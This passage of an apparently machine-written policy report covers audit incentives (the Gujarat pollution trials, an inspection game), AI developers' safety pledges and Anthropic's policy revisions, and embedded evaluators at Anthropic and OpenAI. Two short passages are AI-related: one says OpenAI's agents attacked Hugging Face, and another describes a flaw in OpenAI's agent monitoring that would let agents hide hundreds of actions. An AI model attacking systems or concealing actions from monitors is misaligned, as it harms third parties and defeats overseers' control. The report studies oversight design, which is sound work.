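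| Outcome | Effect of the new system | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | −23 points | −31 to −16 |
| Readings falsely reported as just under the limit | −19 points | −25 to −12 |
| Actual pollution, all pollutants | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Actual water pollution | −0.30 | −0.61 to 0.01 |
| Actual air pollution | −0.05 | −0.16 to 0.06 |
| Readings actually within the limit | +2.7 points | −2.6 to 8.0 |

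Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported dust readings just under the limit at 39 per cent of factories, while the second measurements found such readings at 14 per cent.

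About 30 per cent of factories in each group did not file an audit in a given year, and the worst polluters may have had the most reason not to. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for observable differences between these factories and those that filed, and the result for false compliance was almost unchanged.

### Why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports, and it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, but the researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long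 records of violations.

Pollution fell, but the number of readings within the limit did not clearly rise. This can happen when pollution starts far above the limit. One measure of water pollution is the oxygen that the waste consumes as it breaks down. Among factories whose wastewater received no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. The standard deviation was 203, so a reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. That is more than the limit itself, but it would still leave the average at about 148.

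The reductions came from the dirtiest factories because the regulator mostly reserved its severe penalties for them. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. An honest audit was therefore a risk mainly for factories with very high emissions, and moderate polluters could accept one without cutting their emissions.

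The running game assumes that the developer always pays once an inspection finds a violation. Suppose instead that the regulator punishes only a share s of the violations it finds. A violator that escapes punishment gets 3, the same as one whose inspector hides the violation. On average, violating then brings

4(1 − p) + p[3(1 − s) − 6s] = 4 − p − 9sp

A compliant developer gets −p, so the developer complies only if 9sp is at least 4, which gives

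p ≥ 4/(9s)

If the regulator punishes every violation the monitor finds, the monitor has to inspect 4/9 of all releases, as before. If the regulator punishes half of them, the monitor has to inspect 8/9. If it punishes fewer than 4/9 of them, even inspecting every release won't deter violations, so improving the auditors is worth little when nobody acts on what they find.

The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution equipment. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 but call the numbers "far from definitive".

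### What the trial cannot separate

The four changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have failed alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the work, or share it with the factory. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, an assigned auditor would still be tempted to skip it.

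Auditors began receiving pay for accuracy a year after the other changes, which offers some evidence about its separate effect. Under the new system, the pollution levels auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. There was no similar jump under the old system. This is consistent with the payments making auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so anything else that changed for the same factories at the start of the second year could also have caused the jump.

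The higher fee probably had little effect by itself. It paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more than the old price, but an auditor that had previously taken no samples had to spend about 26,000 more to take and analyse them all. Many auditors therefore gave up some profit by doing the job properly, at least in the short run.

The results also cover only two years. With more time, factories and auditors might have found ways around the scheme, and the auditors could have begun colluding with the colleges that checked them.

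### Doubling inspections at random

The same economists ran a second trial during those years with the regulator's own inspectors. It covered 960 factories, including the 473 in the audit study. Half of the 960 received about twice as many inspections as the rest, and a random draw determined where the extra inspectors went. This design comes close to the committed random inspections of Maschler's game, but the results were disappointing.

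The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports one comparison in which the share of readings within the limit was 2.5 percentage points higher at the factories with extra inspections, from a base of 59.5 per cent. The standard error was 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Pollution levels were almost identical in the two groups. In another comparison, the improvement in compliance barely passed a lenient test of statistical significance.

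The regulator was not more lenient toward the extra violations it found. The officials who set penalties did not know which factories were in the trial's treatment group, and their records show no sign that they treated the two groups differently. The researchers instead suspect that the extra inspections were poorly targeted. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, and the random visits found fewer of these than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Many of the extra inspections therefore went to factories that were unlikely to face those penalties.

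The comparison alone cannot confirm this explanation, because the trial increased inspections and also stopped inspectors from choosing which factories to inspect. The researchers separated the two effects using a model of the regulator's behaviour. They estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

Random inspections can still work elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper on the American workplace safety agency OSHA, finds that randomly assigned inspections reduced serious injuries and illnesses by an average of 9 per cent over the following five years. But it estimates that OSHA could have prevented 66 per cent more injuries at inspected workplaces by sending the same number of inspectors where they would prevent the most injuries.

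Unlike Maschler's inspector, Gujarat's inspectors already had a fair idea of where to find violations, and the trial made them ignore it for half of their visits to the treatment group. The audit reform, by contrast, took the choice of auditor away from the factories, whose knowledge of the market mainly helped them find lenient auditors. A monitor of AI developers could commit to a minimum inspection rate for every developer and still use its judgment to send more inspectors wherever it saw signs of trouble.

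Shortly before the final survey, the researchers also sent some factories a letter reminding them of their legal limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance, which is unsurprising because it changed neither the odds of an inspection nor the penalty.

### Paying AI auditors for vigilance

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) apply the problem of auditors' pay to AI. They model a market in which private regulators supervise AI companies and the government decides how to reward the regulators. Regulators are of high or low quality, and in the main scenarios low-quality regulators never detect unsafe behaviour. Some companies are always unsafe, while others behave safely only under a high-quality regulator.

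The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A vigilant incentive pays every regulator in advance, and the government takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing by a company that the regulator supervises.

A good regulator can earn a lot from bounties while many companies are unsafe, but it earns none from a company that adapts, because such a company is never unsafe when a good regulator is watching. Suppose that high quality costs a regulator 1, that either reward is worth 10, and that the government discovers one in five of the violations a poor regulator misses. The regulator's average profit from supervising a company that adapts is then as follows.

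| Regulator's choice | Company's behaviour | Profit with a bounty | Profit with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | Safe | −1 | 9 |
| Low quality | Unsafe | 0 | 8 |

With a bounty, the regulator that makes the company safe loses money, and the one that does nothing breaks even. A larger bounty would not help, because neither regulator collects it. With the vigilant incentive, high quality pays as long as the reward times the government's chance of discovering a missed violation exceeds the cost of quality. Here the reward has to be more than 5.

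Bova, Di Stefano and Han conclude that vigilant incentives help such markets improve safety. Bounties do worse in their model than in the running game, where a bounty reduced violations but never eliminated them. The results differ because the monitor in the running game also suffers the harm and chooses at the same time as the developer. In their model, the private regulator cares only about its income, and the company can respond to the regulator's quality.

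The accuracy payments in Gujarat were closer to a vigilant incentive than to a bounty. An auditor earned as much for an accurate report on a clean factory as on a dirty one, and lost money if its readings proved wrong. A bounty for every reading over the limit would have encouraged auditors to exaggerate pollution.

The vigilant incentive is in effect a bond on the monitor, so it must also be very large when violations are rarely discovered. The government also needs to discover violations without relying on the regulator it is judging. In Gujarat, engineering colleges made this possible, but the model simply assumes the government can do it. The model has not been tested on real auditors, and its result would be less clear-cut if companies could not tell a good regulator from a poor one.

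### Where the factories stop being a guide

The trial depended on a measurement that two parties could make separately. An auditor and an engineering college could sample the same pipe, use the same method and compare the results with the same legal limit. A developer's claim that a model is safe to release has no agreed unit or limit, and competent evaluators may disagree about it in good faith. Paying evaluators for accuracy would mean paying them to agree with whoever does the second assessment, who might share their blind spot.

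Part of the method would still apply to AI evaluations. If the rules specify the version of the model, the test questions and the scoring method, a second team can repeat a sample of the tests and check whether the evaluator ran them and reported the scores correctly. That would catch the kind of fabrication the researchers found in Gujarat, but it would not show whether the tests measure the danger that matters.

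Even in Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters harder that day. An AI developer has a similar opportunity if it knows when an evaluation will happen and can choose which version of the model to submit.

The trial also had enough audit firms, between 34 and 42 each year, to assign them to factories at random and rank them by accuracy. AI has only a handful of leading developers and perhaps as few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would keep producing the same pairs, and a ranking based on a few repeated tests would mostly reflect luck. If a developer released six models a year and each had a 20 per cent chance of a second assessment, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that none of the six received one.

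Duflo and colleagues expect audit reforms to vary with the market. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. This probably applies to evaluators who have to learn a developer's internal systems. They also say that when a market has only a few auditors, each has a more valuable reputation to protect, which can encourage honest work even when clients choose and pay their auditors. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator's oversight.

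A fixed fee would also be harder to set for AI audits. In Gujarat, the researchers based the fee on the regulator's standard charges for sampling, plus a small margin. There is no comparable price list for testing what a new AI model can do, and a fee that is too low would again tempt auditors to skip the work.

The benefits in Gujarat were also averages over hundreds of factories. A regulator that removes four-fifths of the false reports about ordinary pollution has achieved a great deal, because the remaining fifth account for roughly a fifth of the harm. If a single unsafe model could cause most of the harm, the same improvement would be much less reassuring.

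## Voluntary pledges by AI developers

AI developers usually write their own safety commitments, judge for themselves whether they have kept them, and can change them later, whereas the factories and auditors in Gujarat could not change the rules. The best-known case is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and in 2026 it replaced that promise with narrower ones.

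### The promise to pause

The policy was built on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have a certain safeguard in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. The developer doesn't have to pay for the safeguard until a model needs it, so the promise is easier to make while the danger is still hypothetical.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory safety levels for dangerous pathogens. It put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic would then need security that made theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely, and expert testers would have to try and fail to get dangerous help from the model.

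Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet these requirements. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable.

Tests would trigger the pause. Anthropic would run them every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to give a warning some way below the dangerous level. If a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if it found that the test had been too strict and wrote a better one. If the model really was close to the next level, training would have to wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider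 deleting it.

Anthropic made the pause more credible with two further promises. It would manage its finances so that it could afford to stop, and it would not use other companies' dangerous models to excuse the same danger in its own.

The weak point of Anthropic's policy was that the company's board could change it without anyone else's agreement. The board only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, and publish the change first. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It foresaw loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless AI programme was about to cause a global catastrophe.

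### What version 3.0 changed

In the first year of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one round of tests finished three days late, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The next version extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. In March 2025, the policy still included its main promise, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic, 2025).

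Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | 2023 version | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | When its safeguards fall behind its models | In two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Required at each level | Company plans, and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
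| Risks from competitors' models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | May count in the decision to go ahead |
| Regular public reports | Test results where possible | A risk report every three to six months |
| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, in consultation with the trust |

The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes safety goals and reports its progress toward them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

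Some of the new rules are stricter. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by pointing to risks other developers create anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Outside experts must review a report on a model that could dramatically speed up AI research if the report's public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarifies that Anthropic may pause in situations the policy does not cover, which Anthropic could have done without the clarification.

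### The argument about competitors

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to society depends on what every leading developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

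Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels, such as security against the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

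The argument about competitors is that a lone pause would badly hurt Anthropic and would also make the world less safe. The harm to Anthropic alone is a weak reason to drop the commitment, since a promise to pause only matters when pausing hurts the company. But if a lone pause would make the world less safe, the promise was a mistake and the company was right to change it. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed the policy based on a prediction.

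The running game can show how much competitors matter. Suppose a developer that complies while its competitors carry on without safeguards loses an extra L. Complying then brings −L − p and violating still brings 4 − 10p, so the developer complies only if

p ≥ (4 + L)/9

With no competitors, L is 0 and the monitor has to inspect 4/9 of releases. If L is 2, the monitor has to inspect 2/3 of them. If L is more than 5, the developer violates even when it is certain to be caught, unless the penalty also rises.

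In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that Anthropic's safety policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that someone other than the companies should write the standards and check compliance. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard safety policies once they became inconvenient.

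People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise it and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". In the comments, readers argued over his earlier definition of if-then commitments, in which developers would delay "if needed". One thought it would be odd to read this as a promise to delay only if others did too. The original 2023 policy supports that reader, since its example of a reason to loosen the rules was a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, a far more extreme situation than ordinary commercial competition.

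### Would a conditional promise have lasted?

A promise to pause only if competitors also took precautions would have avoided Anthropic's main objection. In the running game, it would apply only when L was close to 0, so a developer would give up much less by keeping it.

Version 3.0 contains promises of this kind. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It will also try to match a competitor's better safeguard if this is no harder for Anthropic than it was for the competitor, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

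These promises leave out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If there were five competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of showing that its precautions were strong, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

The conditions are also hard to check. Anthropic decides whether it has enough evidence, and admits that it often won't. Its promises depend mostly on what competitors are doing in private, whereas the conditional devices described earlier in the report responded to the other side's commitment, which a player could read.

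A conditional promise would therefore probably have lasted longer than the original, but it would have required less. It also wouldn't have solved Anthropic's other problems, because a company can't tell when to pause if its tests are ambiguous, whatever its competitors do. The three promises were still in place with the same wording in July 2026, but less than five months had passed, too little time to test them.

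### Disputes over what triggers a safeguard

Anthropic's policy influenced other developers, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under most of these frameworks, the developer decides whether its models have crossed a threshold. Karnofsky, as quoted by Gallagher, said that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

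The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has recorded several disputes about such decisions. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

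The same month, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

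xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much more precise rule. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing the rule, it released a programming model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A precise number had removed the argument about measurement, but the company could still argue about which models the rule covered.

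California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project complains that Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, met this requirement with a separate and much thinner document, so its more detailed promises remained voluntary. Anthropic explains in its policy that it deals with legal requirements separately to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most important measures against catastrophic risk.

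All these accounts come from a campaigning critic, and the companies' answers may leave out relevant facts. Even so, none of the disputes went to an independent body that could settle it before the release.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines whether the companies kept these commitments.

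They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models or offered rewards for reporting security flaws. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

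| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83.3% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13.3% |
| Average on marking AI-made audio and images | 92.2% |
| Average on outside reporting of flaws | 34.4% |
| Average on security of model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues also give a higher average of 22.9 per cent in one passage, but this does not fit the scores they report for individual companies.

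A low score means that a company published too little evidence, not necessarily that it broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably reveal more.

High scores can also mislead. Several companies received full scores for marking AI-made audio and images because they had no models that produced either. Every company reported what its models could do, but they would probably have advertised this without a pledge. Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies did before 2023, so the scores cannot show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

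The study is therefore better evidence about whether outsiders can verify the commitments than about whether companies kept them. A promise to "empower" safety teams is too vague to check as written, so Wang and colleagues had to invent their own criteria. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as sufficient evidence, and suggest that six months after signing, companies report what they have done.

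### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

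The accord has four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for any unintended access to other computer systems, during both training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

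The AI Responsibility Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a light approach, adopted while calls for regulation were growing. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

The accord also leaves important choices to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can favour a lenient one, as the Gujarat factories did. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may never learn what the auditor found.

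The companies have since agreed to some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that they would hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The dates improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone can ask on 1 January 2027 whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September with separate promises to admit outside evaluators, which the next section covers.

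### What a broken pledge costs

Without a legal penalty, a pledge depends on the other consequences of breaking it, most obviously the damage to the developer's reputation. Suppose a developer gains 4 by secretly breaking a pledge, would lose R if the public found out, and has a one-in-four chance of exposure. R then has to be at least 16 to deter it. If the developer would also lose 6 to competitors by keeping the pledge, R has to be at least 40.

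Employees raise the chance of exposure because they can see things outsiders can't. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and says it will not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In version 3.0, it also promised to show the complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July 2026, it has instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, but the change also means fewer people could notice a misleading omission.

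Hermle and Leicht expect funders mostly to discourage AI developers from keeping their pledges, because the investors and computing companies that fund expensive models want a return and won't tolerate a long pause. Investors could still punish a developer for breaking its word, especially if they fear an accident or a lawsuit.

A company that falsely claims to have a safeguard may be liable for misleading its customers or investors, so reports about present safeguards carry more legal risk than promises about future ones. A company that openly withdraws a promise has not lied about it, and words such as "aim" and "expect" make a breach harder to prove. Fines can also be small relative to a company's revenue. Gallagher puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation and Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

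Even a severe penalty for breaking a pledge has little effect if the developer can rewrite the pledge first. In the running game, a developer that rewrites its pledge gains 4 and avoids losing L to competitors. It will do so whenever the resulting criticism and resignations reduce its payoff by less than 4 + L, however large the penalty for a breach.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. A one-year notice period would be a simple improvement, because a company facing a costly pause could not escape it by rewriting the policy that week. For this to work, the board could not have the power to delete the notice period. Anthropic could also require the trust's consent to any weakening of the policy, instead of only consulting it. That consent would matter only as far as the trust was independent, and a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy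 and Long-Term Benefit* doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

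## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices or systems under a contract, and so can see much more than the developer publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit such evaluators in the autumn of 2026.

The contracts bind both sides before the evaluators have seen anything. The developer gives up some control over what the public learns, and the evaluator agrees to keep some of what it sees secret. Both promises are needed, because a developer could lose valuable ideas to competitors if evaluators hadn't promised secrecy, and an evaluator with no right to publish would give the developer credibility while telling the public nothing.

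### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match him. He promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

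Outsiders had evaluated both companies' models for years, but on weaker terms. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early tests as informal pilots without any formal commitment to access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR their most capable internal models but approved which non-public information it could disclose.

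METR also helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

A separate pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public received only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in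 OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether anything important was missing.

Publication rights were still in dispute in October, when Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

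### What Anthropic and METR agreed

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

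METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

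In return, METR's team has signed binding agreements and works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can publicly dispute |
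| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. New partners start with less access and narrower publication rights until Anthropic has seen that they can keep secrets and do the work. This precaution is sensible, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company that decides whether it moves up a tier.

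Employee-like access reduces the effort each check takes. If an evaluator with a desk and a login can carry out a check with a quarter of the usual effort, the violation rate in the running example game falls from 1/7 to 1/28, even if the evaluator never commits to an inspection rate. The METR agreement reduces effort in this way, but only for matters the evaluators are allowed to examine.

### Why the redaction categories come first

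A company that decides on redactions only after reading a report can call any embarrassing passage a trade secret. Agreeing beforehand on which categories of information may be redacted leaves less room for this. The company still judges which passages fall into those categories, so the evaluator's right to object matters too.

A redaction is weaker evidence of a violation the more often compliant developers redact. Suppose one developer in seven has broken a rule, and every violator redacts the evidence. If one in ten compliant developers redacts the same kind of passage, a redaction raises the chance of a violation from 14 to about 63 per cent. If eight in ten do, the chance rises only to about 17 per cent.

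AI is probably closer to the second case. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. So honest companies will redact a lot, and readers will need the evaluator's opinion of whether each redaction was justified.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

Three weeks after the agreement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It tested deep access and heavy redaction, but not the October terms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing that the work had begun well before Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

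For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on redacted information. A German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* sets out these terms.

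METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

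METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

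Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table showing which key pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent about its evidence, and that the public would have to trust METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

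METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot judge whether METR's doubts were justified.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give it. Readers of the redacted report cannot tell which is the case, though an independent body with access to the full version could.

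METR published an unwelcome conclusion despite the redactions. It also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This matters because the company's safety policy has special rules for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for those rules. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

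METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, when its review of part of the company's February risk report found that the part did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access in October. This is a good sign, but one case cannot show that evaluators never lose anything by being critical.

The October terms might not have led to a much fuller report. They would have required Anthropic to fit each redaction into an agreed category and allowed METR to say whether it accepted the redaction. But Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and these were a large part of what METR examined. If the categories cover such details, readers of future reports will still depend heavily on METR's word.

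### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. All four study the safety of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
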